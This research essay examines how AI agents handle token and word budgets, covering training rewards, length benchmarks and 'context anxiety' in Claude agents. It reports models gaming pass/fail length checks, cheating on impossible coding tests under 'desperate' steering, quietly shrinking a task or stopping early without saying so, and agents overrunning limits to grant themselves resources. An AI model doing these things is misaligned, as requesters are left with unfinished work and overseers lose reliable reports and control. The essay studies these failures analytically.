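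The threshold also depends on the stakes. If stopping early would leave the password flaw in place and lose the owner 100 points instead of 20, the agent should continue unless p is above one half. If the number might instead be a value commitment whose breach would lose 1,000 points, and stopping when it is only a guess still loses 20, a 2% chance is enough reason to stop. An agent that considered only the worst outcome would stop even at p = 0.01, because losing 100 points is worse than losing 20.

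### The case for keeping to the number

All of this depends on the agent's estimate of p, and underestimating p does more harm than overestimating it. If the agent believes p is 0.1 when it is really 0.3, it continues at an expected loss of 30 points when stopping would have lost 14, so the mistake adds 16 points. Believing p is 0.3 when it is really 0.1 adds only 8. The same model may also serve many people, and its misreading would affect them all. An agent that is poor at judging limits, as the price experiments suggest some models may be, could do better by always stopping.

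Other people may have made plans that depend on the number. Perhaps the owner has booked a developer from five to six to fix whatever the review finds, or shares a monthly token allowance with a colleague who has a job to run tonight. The agent can't see either arrangement, and the owner may not have thought to mention it. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, makes a related argument about instructions from businesses that deploy them. An airline might tell its customer service assistant not to discuss the weather. The instruction looks odd, but a new employee would probably guess that the airline doesn't want to seem to be giving authoritative advice about delays. Anthropic wants Claude to give such instructions the same benefit of the doubt, but less of it when the instructions could do more harm.

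Predictability is valuable in itself. Someone who runs a thousand reviews with a budget of 30,000 tokens each knows that the total won't exceed 30 million if the agents stay within budget. If each agent finds a good reason to use 20% more, the total is 36 million, and nobody decided to use the extra 6 million. Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, but it acknowledges that rules make violations easier to identify and make a model harder to manipulate. An attacker could leave a note in the shop's repository saying that the token budget no longer applies. Claude is supposed to treat instructions it finds in a file as information rather than orders, but an agent that never exceeds its budget would be safe from this trick even if it believed the note.

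The most serious worry is that agents will grant themselves resources. A limit is one of the few controls a person has over software they aren't watching. If the agent may set the limit aside whenever it concludes that the owner would approve, the limit fails when the agent's judgment is bad, which is when the owner needs it most. The models that Bai and colleagues tested also tended to underestimate how many tokens they would use, so an agent that allows itself 6,000 more may well need another 6,000 after that.

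These are strong reasons not to overrun silently, especially in unattended jobs that run many times. They hardly apply to an extra sixty words in a report, which the owner can see and skip. They don't justify hiding that a file went unread, and they don't rule out asking for a larger budget, since the owner still decides.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The 27 October version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, tells the assistant to identify which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and goals, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate (OpenAI, 2025). Continuing past a stated budget depends on such assumptions, and so does stopping there with the job unfinished. The same version lists controlling side effects and staying within bounds among the ways to limit the damage from mistakes. OpenAI's *Our approach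 to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. Spending the owner's money is arguably a side effect, so an agent could cite this guidance either for finishing the review or for keeping to the budget.

Anthropic wants Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, but someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content rewritten. Claude should also consider the goal behind a request. If it is asked to fix one bug and notices others, it should point them out but needn't fix them. For the security review, that suggests the agent should tell the owner about the password file even if it doesn't read the file.

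Anthropic wants Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but lists asking more than necessary during simple tasks as a fault. The same list includes doing a watered-down version of a task without telling the user why. A 790-word report that doesn't mention the unread file looks very much like an example of this.

Anthropic admits that its models may not always live up to the constitution, and its developer documentation describes some that tend to interpret instructions literally. *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* warns developers that this model "interprets prompts literally and explicitly", particularly at lower effort settings. The model doesn't apply an instruction about one item to others, or infer requests that the developer didn't make. Anthropic presents this partly as an advantage, because it makes the model more precise and suits automated pipelines that need predictable behaviour.

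Code review shows the drawback. If a developer tells Opus 4.8 to report only high-severity issues, the model may investigate as thoroughly as before but leave out the bugs it judges less severe. Anthropic cautions that a review system tuned for an earlier model might therefore seem to catch fewer bugs, even though Opus 4.8 is better at finding them. The developer loses information much as the shop owner did, although the limit here is a phrase rather than a number. In this case the model had already found the extra bugs, so reporting them would have taken little extra effort.

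Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says the latest Claude models are trained to follow instructions precisely. If a user asks "can you suggest some changes", the models sometimes only suggest changes, even though the user wanted them made. The guide's overview lists literal instruction following among the distinguishing traits of Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. It doesn't list the trait for Opus 5 or Opus 5.5, but those entries cover only what changed from earlier models, so the newer ones may have kept it. Anthropic advises developers who want more than they literally asked for to say so in the prompt.

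## How training teaches models to keep within limits

A model may take a stated number literally because its training rewarded it for doing so. After a language model learns to predict text, developers usually refine it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts the same problem several times, and a program or another model scores each attempt. Training then makes attempts with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. Any limit that affects the scores therefore affects how the model later behaves, even if no prompt mentioned it.

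### Cutting off long attempts

Developers usually cap the length of each attempt during training. An attempt that reaches the cap seldom contains a final answer, so it gets no reward, and some scoring rules also subtract points. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, points out that this can penalise sound reasoning just for being long, which may confuse the model about whether the reasoning was good. When the researchers left cut-off attempts out of the training update, their model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 30% to 36%.

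*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still lists this technique, but it doesn't always help. *VL Norm* (2025) tested it on a number puzzle with a much smaller model and found it ineffective. The technique produced the longest responses of any method compared, probably because it removed the penalty for overlong attempts.

A model trained under a cap learns to finish within roughly that length, whatever the request says. It also learns that an unfinished answer is worth nothing. That lesson is sensible if software will enforce the same limit later, but wrong for a guess like the shop owner's 30,000 tokens, because the agent could have exceeded it to finish the review.

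### Charging for extra length

The ByteDance team also tried a gentler penalty that grows with length. If n is the length of an answer in tokens, M the maximum length and Z the width of a penalty zone just below it, the penalty is

0 if n ≤ M − Z,

((M − Z) − n) / Z if M − Z < n ≤ M,

−1 if n > M.

The team set M to 20,480 and Z to 4,096, so the zone began at 16,384 tokens. An answer of 18,432 tokens is halfway through the zone and gets a penalty of (16,384 − 18,432) / 4,096 = −0.5. The training software adds this to a score of 1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one. A correct answer of that length therefore scores 0.5, well above the −1 for a short wrong answer.

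*DAPO* uses 16 attempts at each problem, and whether training makes the long answer more likely depends on the other 15. Suppose the problem is hard, and the long answer is correct while the other 15 are short and wrong. The average score is about −0.91, so the long answer is above average and training makes it more likely. On an easy problem, 14 of the short attempts might be correct and one wrong, which puts the average at about 0.84. The same long answer is now below average, so training makes it less likely even though it is correct.

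This is fairly close to how an agent should treat a guess, since extra length is discouraged unless it gets a hard job done. But the penalty per token jumps from zero at 16,384 tokens, the same kind of sudden change that could hold the shop's agent at exactly 30,000. The penalty zone is also the same for every problem, and the model learns it as a general habit rather than a response to a number in the request.

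Adding the penalty raised the team's competition accuracy from 38% to 41%. In the *VL Norm* experiments, it produced the shortest responses, which limited the model's exploration of different approaches and its performance. The two groups used different tasks, models and penalty zones, so the penalty may help only where the zone allows responses long enough for the task.

### Rewarding a match with the number in the prompt

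Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put the number into the request itself. They took a small model that had already learned to reason through mathematics problems and added an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to each problem. The numbers were random, from 100 to 4,000. In one variant, L1-Exact, the reward is

(1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |target − tokens used|.

L1-Exact penalizes overruns and equal shortfalls by the same amount, even when the difference is a single token. With a target of 1,000 tokens, a correct answer scores 1 at 1,000 tokens and 0.91 at 700 or 1,300. The model therefore has a reason to use its full budget even when it could solve the problem with fewer tokens.

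The other variant, L1-Max, treats the number as a maximum. A wrong answer scores 0, and a correct one scores

0.5 + α × (limit − tokens used),

with the result kept between 0 and 1. A correct answer exactly at the limit scores 0.5. If α is again 0.0003, one that is 300 tokens over scores 0.41 and one that is 300 under scores 0.59. An overrun does lower the reward, but the next token costs the same just after the limit as just before it. Aggarwal and Welleck chose the 0.5 so that a correct answer slightly over the limit would still beat a wrong one.

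L1-Max is better training for handling an estimate, because it penalizes tokens at a steady rate, much as the shop owner does. L1-Exact would teach the shop's agent to aim for 30,000 tokens whether the review needed 10,000 or 36,000. But both variants share a weakness. Their training used random token numbers unrelated to each problem's difficulty, so the model had no reason to treat a number as someone's estimate of the work.

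After training, L1-Exact's average length was within about 3% of the target on mathematics and within 20% to 40% on other kinds of question it hadn't trained on. When Aggarwal and Welleck trained it for longer, the error on general reasoning questions fell from 21% to 11%, but accuracy at the longer lengths dropped slightly. They think sticking more closely to the target left the model less free to reason at length about harder problems.

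In one example, L1-Exact was asked to solve a problem about complex numbers in 512 tokens. It set the problem up correctly but then added 104,976 and 186,624 to get 391,600, which is 100,000 too many, and gave the wrong answer. With 3,600 tokens, it added correctly, checked its square root and got the right answer, 540. Across the model's outputs, words associated with checking and self-correction were about twice as frequent at 4,096 tokens as at 512.

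At least one company has used these rewards to train its own model. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes about 300 training steps with the L1-Exact reward, followed by about 100 with L1-Max. The developers added "Think for maximum N tokens" to the prompts, choosing N from five values between 1,024 and 16,384.

### Marking a word limit as met or missed

Word limits are convenient for testing models because a program can easily check them. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a widely used test. Its 541 prompts contain 25 kinds of instruction, including "Answer with at least / around / at most {N} words," and a program marks each instruction as followed or not.

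One IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requires fewer than 487 words. The program that scores replies doesn't check whether the facts are right, so a reply giving only a name, a place and a year passes, and a careful 400-word history gets the same mark. A reply of 500 words gets the same failing mark as one of 5,000. Even an instruction to write "around" a certain number of words is scored as pass or fail, so IFEval can't record that an answer went slightly over for a good reason.

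By 2025 many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, found that most were overfitted to its small set of instructions and did much worse on new ones. Their successor test, IFBench, has 58 new kinds of instruction, including one that requires a word count between two given numbers.

They also used such checks as a reward. Training an 8-billion-parameter model this way raised its score on IFEval's length instructions from 68.6% to 89.3%, but lowered its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answers, from 33.5 to 21.3. Its scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell only slightly.

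Pyatkin and colleagues give an example of this going badly wrong. A model had to work out how far a flower shop should cut its prices to earn the most profit, in a response of at least 972 words with several highlighted passages and certain keywords, such as "interview" and "shoulder". It repeated the highlighted keywords over and over and never attempted the problem.

To counter this, they added a second model that scored each response's overall quality. A response that met its constraints gained an extra point if the second model rated it highly and lost half a point if it didn't. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score was 30, compared with 44.6 for training on the checks alone.

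A pass/fail reward for staying within a word count is the least suitable of these rewards when the count is only an estimate. It gives no credit for useful work past the estimate and doesn't penalize a model for leaving work unfinished to stay under it. The shop's 790-word review would pass, but an 860-word review that reported the password flaw would fail if the program treated 800 words as a maximum.

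### Training agents to stay strictly within a budget

The methods so far score a single answer, whereas an agent has to spread its budget over many steps. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) at Apple and the University of Oxford studied this problem in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. They trained two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. Most of the tasks came from AppWorld, a simulation in which an agent writes Python code to do everyday jobs through apps such as Spotify and Venmo. Each agent trained with only one type of budget, set in steps, tokens or API calls (requests to an app). The researchers also trained agents to move around and handle objects in BabyAI, a simple grid world described in text.

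The prompt gave the total budget, and the software reported how much remained after each step. The agents were right to treat the budget as a limit rather than a guess, because the prompt told them to solve the task "while staying strictly within" it. When a budget is only a guess, the key factor is how each reward scores an overrun relative to an unfinished job.

Lamb and colleagues compared eleven rewards. The table applies five of them to the shop's review, which has a budget of 30,000 tokens but would take 36,000 to finish.

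| Reward | Treatment of an overrun | Finished at 36,000 tokens | Unfinished at 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO-Std | Ignores it | 1 | 0 |
| Linear-Mag | Subtracts more the larger it is, up to 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | Subtracts more the larger it is, levelling off towards 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Gate | Gives no credit for success | 0 | 0 |
| Gate-Neg | Gives −1 whatever the result | −1 | 0 |

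Linear-Mag adapts DAPO's penalty to budgets that vary by task. An agent does better by finishing the review under Linear-Mag and Sigmoid-Gate, gains nothing by finishing under Gate, and does better by stopping and failing under Gate-Neg. Lamb and colleagues trace Gate-Neg to the developers of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and report that other developers have used penalties that grow steadily.

Before this training, the larger agent stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of its runs. With 36 steps allowed, it finished 37% of the AppWorld tasks within budget, and the smaller agent finished 19%. Training on task success alone helped, but the agents still often exceeded their budgets. The better budget-based rewards increased both the share of tasks finished within budget and the share of runs that stayed within it.

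Some of this improvement came from making more API calls in each step. Agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or a reward called Dual made about 1.9 calls per step when they had 10 steps, and about 1.5 or 1.6 when they had 32. The agent trained on success alone made about one call per step whatever its budget, although its prompt contained the same advice to combine calls.

Gate-Neg generally kept agents within budget most often, but its share of tasks finished within budget averaged 6.0 percentage points below that of the best reward at each budget across all the experiments. The gap was 3.3 points for Gate and 2.9 for Dual, which penalizes both exceeding the budget and the size of the excess. Lamb and colleagues suggest that Gate-Neg's heavy penalty may make an agent hesitate near the limit. The smaller differences may be due to chance, because most of the comparisons used only one training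 run per reward. When the researchers repeated one Linear-Mag run, results at some budgets differed by about ten points.

They also let the agents continue past the limit and counted every finished task, whether or not it was within budget. Agents that used more resources generally finished more tasks, and agents generally used more steps and tokens when the stated budget was higher. A stated budget that is too low can therefore reduce the work an agent completes, even when no software enforces it.

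The habit carried over to budgets that the agents had never trained on. The larger model trained with six step budgets between 10 and 29, and the researchers tested it with budgets from 4 to 36. The better rewards kept their advantage at untrained budgets both inside and outside the training range. On harder AppWorld tasks with unfamiliar apps, the larger model kept finishing more tasks as the budget rose above 29. The improvements also held without retraining in ASTRA, a separate set of personal-assistant tasks. However, the researchers tested token budgets only within the range used in training, and the ASTRA prompts repeated the instruction to stay strictly within budget.

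As in L1, training paired budgets with tasks at random. The lowest budgets were very tight because the researchers set them at the 1st percentile of what an agent trained only for success had used. An agent could easily get 10 steps for a task that needed 25. This training gives an agent no practice in treating a budget as evidence about the task, or in recognising when a requester's guess must be wrong.

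### Whether the habit carries over to ordinary requests

These experiments measured how well models keep to limits when training scored them on doing so. They didn't test how models respond to a number casually offered as an estimate. A model trained to stay strictly within 20 steps may also stop at "about 30,000 tokens" with a file unread, but that is an inference from these results.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained small models on pass-or-fail checks, including checks of length. Across five setups, the share of IFBench prompts whose constraints the models met rose from 27% to 45%. But another AI model rated how well the responses answered the underlying request, and the average rating fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10.

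Some loss of quality is unavoidable, because a constraint can rule out the best answer. But the ratings also fell by an average of 1.26 points on prompts where the model had met the constraint both before and after training. The constraint didn't require these worse answers, since the original model had already satisfied it with better ones. The responses also became shorter, and the smallest model's average length fell from 485 tokens to 152.

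Released models show a similar pattern. OLMo 3's developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, which included checks of this kind. In all three pairs that Yoon and colleagues compared, the later version met more constraints and gave worse answers. The training included other tasks too, so the checks may not be the only cause.

Much larger models can also fail this way. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one request scored 9.33 out of 10. When the researchers added a requirement to include exactly five numbers, it replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which met the requirement but scored 2. Among the leading models they tested, those that met more constraints tended to give worse answers. Developers have an incentive to accept this tradeoff, because the evaluation company Artificial Analysis uses only the constraint score from IFBench to rate how well models follow instructions.

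Three further tests provide the closest evidence on ordinary requests, using written criteria to judge responses to a wider range of instructions. Models trained only on the checks beat their original versions in 14 of 45 comparisons, so the loss of quality extended beyond the constraints used in training. However, these tests judge the content of responses and don't measure how much time or how many tokens an agent uses.

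The damage comes from rewarding models only for meeting the constraint. Yoon and colleagues also tried adding a small bonus for responses to which the original model would have assigned a reasonably high probability given the request without the constraint. With this bonus, the models met 35% of the constraints, up from 27%, and their average rating stayed at about 4.6. They outperformed their original versions in 40 of the 45 further comparisons.

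The results from Apple and Oxford weaken the inference for token budgets. The developer of the Qwen3.5 models had already refined them before the researchers began, yet the models often exceeded their budgets despite instructions in the prompt to stay within them. The inference is stronger for a request such as "about 800 words", because models have trained on very similar length checks. A model that learned to meet those checks by giving worse answers could easily do the same for the shop owner.

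## Token countdowns and context limits in running agents

An agent can also stop because of a token count that the requester never gave. The software running the agent may report how many tokens it has used and how many remain. An agent that has learned to finish within limits may start wrapping up when few tokens seem to remain, so the shop's owner could get a shallow review.

The token figure shown to an agent often describes its context window, which is a hard limit. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the API rejects a request that is already too long for the window and stops a response that reaches the end of it. But the job can continue after the window fills if the harness summarises the conversation or starts a new agent with notes from the old one. In such a harness, the agent can use the remaining space to judge how soon that will happen, but not how much work the requester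 wants.

### What the model receives

Some Claude models receive a running count of the tokens left in their context window, a feature Anthropic calls context awareness. With every request, the API adds a line to the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the conversation) giving the window's total size, such as 200,000 tokens. After each tool call, it adds an update, such as 35,000 tokens used and 165,000 left. Developers don't send these messages or switch them on. Anthropic intends the feature to let a model manage a long job without guessing how much space remains.

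The API sends the token count to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5, but not to Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5 or Fable 5.1.

A model can stop too early even when its token count is accurate, because it still has to judge whether the remaining tokens are enough for the rest of the task. It then has to choose whether to continue, save its work or finish quickly.

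### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and "context anxiety"

Cognition makes Devin, a coding agent whose sessions can last for hours. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes the model as the first the company had seen that was aware of its own context window. As the window filled, the model summarised its progress and became more decisive about applying fixes to finish its tasks.

That would be sensible if space were short. But Cognition found that the model would cut corners or leave work unfinished when it estimated that its context window was nearly full, even with ample space left. Cognition called this behaviour "context anxiety", though the name doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

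The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its wrong estimates were very precise. Cognition doesn't explain the error, which is puzzling if the API was supplying accurate counts, as Anthropic describes. A developer reading the agent's log could trust the figures because they are so precise.

The approaching limit changed how the model worked as well as when it stopped. It ran many tool calls in parallel early in the context window, which used up the space faster, and became more cautious later. It also wrote more notes to itself as the window filled, and sometimes spent more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem. Some notes paraphrased the task and left out important details, and Devin performed worse when Cognition relied on the model's notes instead of its own memory system.

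The model that had these problems was otherwise a clear improvement. After Cognition rebuilt Devin around it, the agent was twice as fast and 12% better on the company's tests of junior developers' work.

Cognition first tried telling the model firmly not to wrap up. An instruction at the start of the prompt wasn't enough, so the company had to repeat it at the end. Cognition doesn't say why, but it may be because, late in a long session, the opening instruction is much further back than the latest token count.

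A different remedy worked better than Cognition expected. Cognition switched on a million-token context window that Anthropic was then testing, but capped Devin's actual use at 200,000 tokens. The model then behaved normally, without the shortcuts.

### What the larger window tested

Cognition's trick amounts to an informal experiment on the model's beliefs, because it changed how much room the model appeared to have but not how much it could use. The API displays the total window available to the request, so the model was presumably shown a total of a million tokens. After using 150,000, it would have seen 850,000 remaining instead of 50,000, although Cognition's cap still allowed it only another 50,000.

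Models become less accurate and recall less as their context grows, which Anthropic calls context rot. If context rot had caused the shortcuts, they should have appeared after about the same number of tokens with either window. They disappeared instead, which suggests that the model was reacting to its estimate of the remaining space.

Cognition doesn't report how many runs it made or how often the agent stopped early with each window, so readers can't tell how large the effect was. It also doesn't say whether it used the same tasks for both. The people judging the results presumably knew which setting was on, and the test version may have differed from the ordinary service in ways unrelated to the token count.

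A cleaner test would keep the context window and the tasks the same and change only the displayed number, making it too low in some runs and too high in others. The study by Nabi and colleagues comes closer to this because it separates stating a cap from enforcing one.

The trick could also do harm in a simpler harness that just ends the run at 200,000 tokens. A model shown 800,000 tokens remaining has no reason to save its work, so the agent could lose anything it hadn't written down.

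### Compaction and context resets

Anthropic encountered the same behaviour in its own software. In March 2026, it published an engineer's account of agents that built complete applications over several hours. The account defines context anxiety as wrapping up work prematurely when a model nears what it believes is its context limit.

The usual remedy for a full context window is compaction, in which software summarises the earlier conversation and the same agent continues from the shortened history. Compaction alone wasn't enough for Sonnet 4.5 to perform well on long tasks. According to Anthropic, this is because compaction doesn't give the agent a clean slate, so context anxiety can persist even after the summary frees space.

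A context reset did work. The harness cleared the window, started a fresh agent and gave it a structured handover describing the state of the work and the next steps. Resets made the harness more complex, slowed each run and used extra tokens. They also depend heavily on the handover. If the shop's first agent had recorded only "password reset: checked", its successor would have had no reason to open the second file.

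A summary can also change what a budget means. Suppose the owner wrote "about 30,000 tokens, but use more if you find something serious", and the summary shortened this to "token limit: 30,000". An agent continuing from that summary would obey a hard limit that nobody had set. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* offers developers a summarising instruction that should prevent this. It tells the model to state exactly what the user asked for, decided or ruled out, staying close to the user's words, and to condense its own reasoning much more.

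The engineer found that context anxiety had largely disappeared with Opus 4.5. The new harness dropped the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the change more strongly, reporting that in the same harness the behaviour "was gone" and the resets had become "dead weight". Anthropic concludes that harnesses encode assumptions about what a model can't do, and that these assumptions go out of date as models improve.

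Neither account reports how often either model stopped early. Anthropic credits the new model, but the display may also have played a part. Anthropic's current list of models that receive the automatic count includes no Opus models, so Opus 4.5 may have had no countdown to react to during these builds.

### The "desperate" pattern inside Sonnet 4.5

Some evidence about the same model comes from its internal activity. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) had Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They recorded the model's internal activity on the stories for each emotion, averaged it, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. This gave them a vector for each emotion, a pattern whose strength they could measure at any point in a text. They could also add a vector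 to the model's activity to see how its behaviour changed, a technique called steering.

Sofroniew and colleagues give the example of a coding session in which the model had used much of its token budget without finishing the user's request. The model wrote in its reasoning, "We're at 501k tokens, so I need to be efficient." As it considered its budget, the "desperate" vector became more active and the "happy" vector less active. They take this as a sign that the model associates token limits with negative reactions.

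This is a single excerpt, and the examples came from the transcripts, out of more than 6,000, in which a given vector was most active. It shows that the association can occur but not how often. The model also kept going after that point, saying it would continue with the remaining tasks.

A separate experiment tested whether the "desperate" vector affects behaviour. It used seven coding tasks whose tests no legitimate solution could pass, so the model could either admit this or cheat, for instance by writing code that worked only on the test cases. As the researchers raised the steering strength from −0.1 to +0.1, measured relative to the usual size of the model's internal activity, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. Steering with the "calm" vector reduced cheating from about 65% to about 10%.

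In one task, the model had to add up a list of numbers faster than ordinary code could. It cheated in 30% of attempts without steering and in every attempt with the "desperate" vector at +0.05. The text of the published example showed no clear sign of desperation, so an owner couldn't rely on an agent's tone to tell when it was cutting corners.

Together, the two findings make it plausible that a low token count activates the vector, which then causes shortcuts. However, the steering experiment used impossible tests rather than token budgets, and Sofroniew and colleagues didn't measure whether a countdown makes cheating more common. They also stress that their results don't imply that the model has any subjective experience of emotion.

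The paper prompted a small independent test of Sonnet 4.5, *Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?*, which used 250 API calls. In one condition, the prompt included a warning that about 500 tokens remained for the response, although the model had plenty. On a task that asked for a plan followed by code, the plans became about 35% shorter relative to the code, but the model still completed every task correctly, as it did without the warning. When the API instead cut responses off at 250 tokens without warning, 82% were incomplete.

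The post reports that 20% to 44% of answers got worse under pressure with nothing in their wording to show it. The highest figure comes from a 250-token cap that the model wasn't told about, so it couldn't have been reacting to the cap. Each task also required only a single response, so the results are weak evidence about how an agent behaves when it sees a countdown over several hours.

### Task budgets that run down too fast

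Anthropic's task budgets are soft token countdowns that a developer can set. Anthropic offers them on most of the newer models that don't receive the automatic context-window count, and on none of those that do. The countdown covers the model's reasoning, tool calls, tool results and written output.

A task budget can span many requests, while max_tokens, the enforced limit, caps the output of each request. Anthropic recommends using the budget to pace the model and max_tokens as the absolute ceiling.

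In June 2026, Anthropic warned developers about budgets that are clearly too small for the work, such as 20,000 tokens for a coding task that would take several hours. Given such a budget, Claude may decline the task, aggressively reduce its scope, or stop early with a partial result. Anthropic advises developers who see unexpected refusals or early stops after setting a budget to raise it before adjusting anything else.

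The API won't prevent this mistake. Its minimum budget is also 20,000 tokens, so it would accept the shop owner's 30,000.

Quietly reducing the scope of a review is more dangerous than refusing the task, because the result can look like a finished review. A refusal alerts the owner to the problem straight away.

The countdown can also fall too fast because of an accounting error. The server normally tracks the budget itself, but a developer's software can send its own figure for the tokens remaining. This is useful when the software has replaced old messages with a summary and the server can no longer count them. If the software sends a reduced figure and also resends the whole conversation, the server deducts the same tokens again.

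Suppose the owner's 30,000 is a task budget and the agent has used 10,000 tokens. The software reports 20,000 remaining, but the server subtracts the 10,000 used tokens again because they are still in the conversation, so the countdown shows the model only 10,000. After 15,000 tokens, the countdown would reach zero with half the budget unused. Anthropic warns that Claude then wraps up earlier than the budget allows. The developer may have trouble finding the cause, because the API shows the countdown only to the model.

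A new turn gets a fresh budget, but Anthropic currently counts earlier turns against it for as long as they remain in the context. If the budget is set at 30,000 tokens, the review ends after 28,600, and the owner replies "Continue", the agent could start its second turn with a countdown showing only about 1,400 tokens. To get the other password file read, the owner would need to raise the budget as well as ask for more work.

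### Whether to hide the countdown

*Prompting Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's guide to one of its newer models, recommends hiding token countdowns from the model where possible. According to the guide, the model occasionally suggests starting a new session, offers to summarise and hand over, or trims its own work in very long sessions. Anthropic considers these cases rare and says the most common trigger is a harness that shows the model a countdown of remaining tokens. If the harness must show one, Anthropic suggests also telling the model that it has ample context left and shouldn't stop or summarise because of context limits.

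The reassurance helps only if it is true. If the window is nearly full and the harness can't compact the conversation, the API will cut the model off in the middle of its work. In October 2025, Anthropic was already recommending a more informative prompt for Sonnet 4.5. Unlike a bare token count, it tells the model that the harness will compact the context automatically at the limit, so there is no need to stop early over tokens. The current version in Anthropic's general guide also tells the model to save its progress before the context refreshes.

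A task budget, which shows the model a countdown of its remaining tokens, is appropriate when the developer wants the model to do less as the tokens run out. The advice to hide countdowns applies when the number only measures context space that the harness can renew. In that case, showing it gives the model a reason to stop that is unrelated to what the requester wants.

Hiding the count doesn't prevent every early stop. Late in a long session, Fable 5 sometimes announces its next step but then ends its turn without taking it, or asks for permission it doesn't need. Fable 5.1 can do the same on complex unattended jobs. Anthropic's general guide also lists early stopping in long agent prompts among the behaviours to watch for in Haiku 5.5, another model that doesn't receive the automatic window count.

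For both Fable models, Anthropic recommends a prompt telling the model that the user isn't watching and can't answer questions during the task. The prompt also tells the model to check its last paragraph before ending its turn and, if it finds a plan or a promise there, to do that work immediately. The version for Fable 5.1 adds "Do not stop because the context or session is long." Anthropic reports that the opening sentence about the absent user accounts for much of the effect.

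Anthropic cautions that this prompt can make Fable 5.1 less likely to ask about ambiguous requests. That is a drawback for budgets, because asking is often the best choice when an agent can't tell whether a budget is a guess or a hard limit. A second instruction in the same guide partly makes up for this. If one part of a job is blocked, the model should complete the others, say exactly what it left out and why, and let the user decide whether to reduce the scope. An agent following that instruction might still leave the second password file unread, but it would say so in its report.

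### Models from other developers

Cognition's and Anthropic's reports of context anxiety all concern Claude models, so we can't tell from them how widespread the behaviour is. Other models do respond to displayed budgets, as Lamb and colleagues' Qwen3.5 agents did, but those agents had been trained to stay within budgets. Responding to a stated total is also different from stopping early after misjudging the space left.

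OpenAI says GPT-5.5 interprets prompts literally and thoroughly, and advises developers to define success criteria and stopping rules, especially for long tasks. The advice also suits context anxiety, though OpenAI isn't reporting that problem here. If a token count is the only stopping rule in the prompt, a literal model may well use it. The shop's owner could instead ask the agent to stop once it has read every file involved in resetting a password.

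## What is lost when text is cut to a word limit

The shop owner's "about 800 words" limits what the owner reads, whereas the token budget mostly limits the work done to produce it. A text can fit a word limit because the system cut it off there, because the model compressed it by making the same points in fewer words, or because the model left something out. Only compression and omission are literal compliance, since a model whose text is cut off has overrun the limit.

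A text that is cut off can look complete and give a wrong answer, though the damage usually shows. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition problem whose answer is 117. A small model worked this out but hit its cap of 8,192 tokens while writing the answer, so its text ends with "answer is 11".

Compression and omission are harder to notice, and one can turn into the other. In *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero et al., 2026), models wrote military planning briefs from packets of documents. One packet named seven partner governments in a table. Claude Opus 5 cited the table three times in its brief but wrote only "willing regional partners". The phrase is short and accurate, but it doesn't tell a planner which embassies to call.

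### How closely models keep to a stated length

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, asked 26 models to write exactly, at most or at least a given number of words, from 16 to 8,192. They stated these lengths without enforcing them. For exact lengths, if d is the deviation as a fraction of the target, the score is

100·e^(5d) if the text is too short,

100·e^(−2d) if it is too long.

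A text that is 20% short scores 37, and one that is 20% over scores 67. Overruns lose fewer points because a reader can delete surplus words. This scoring suits an estimate much better than the pass-or-fail checks common in training.

Most models were poor at hitting an exact length. The best, o3-mini, scored 75.4 and missed by 13% on average, while 23 of the 26 scored below 60. The models did far better when given a maximum length, with 19 scoring above 90, but any shorter text satisfies a maximum.

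Part of the problem is that models misjudge how much they have written. When asked to add a word count to their answers, they tended to report too few words for texts that ran over a short limit and too many for texts that fell short of a long one. GLM-4-9B-Chat reported the requested number even when its answer was a different length. An agent's note that its report is 790 words long is therefore weak evidence of the report's actual length.

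These models are now old. A successor test in *Length Value Model* (2026) keeps the tasks and target numbers but counts tokens instead of words, so its scores aren't comparable with the originals. *MA-Bench* covers newer models, but at only one length. Its prompt states that text beyond 3,000 words won't count, and the software removes any excess before grading.

| Model | Average words written | Briefs over 3,000 words |
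|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2,034 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2,333 | 0 of 50 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,819 | 10 of 30 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 3,315 | 23 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,654 | 27 of 30 |
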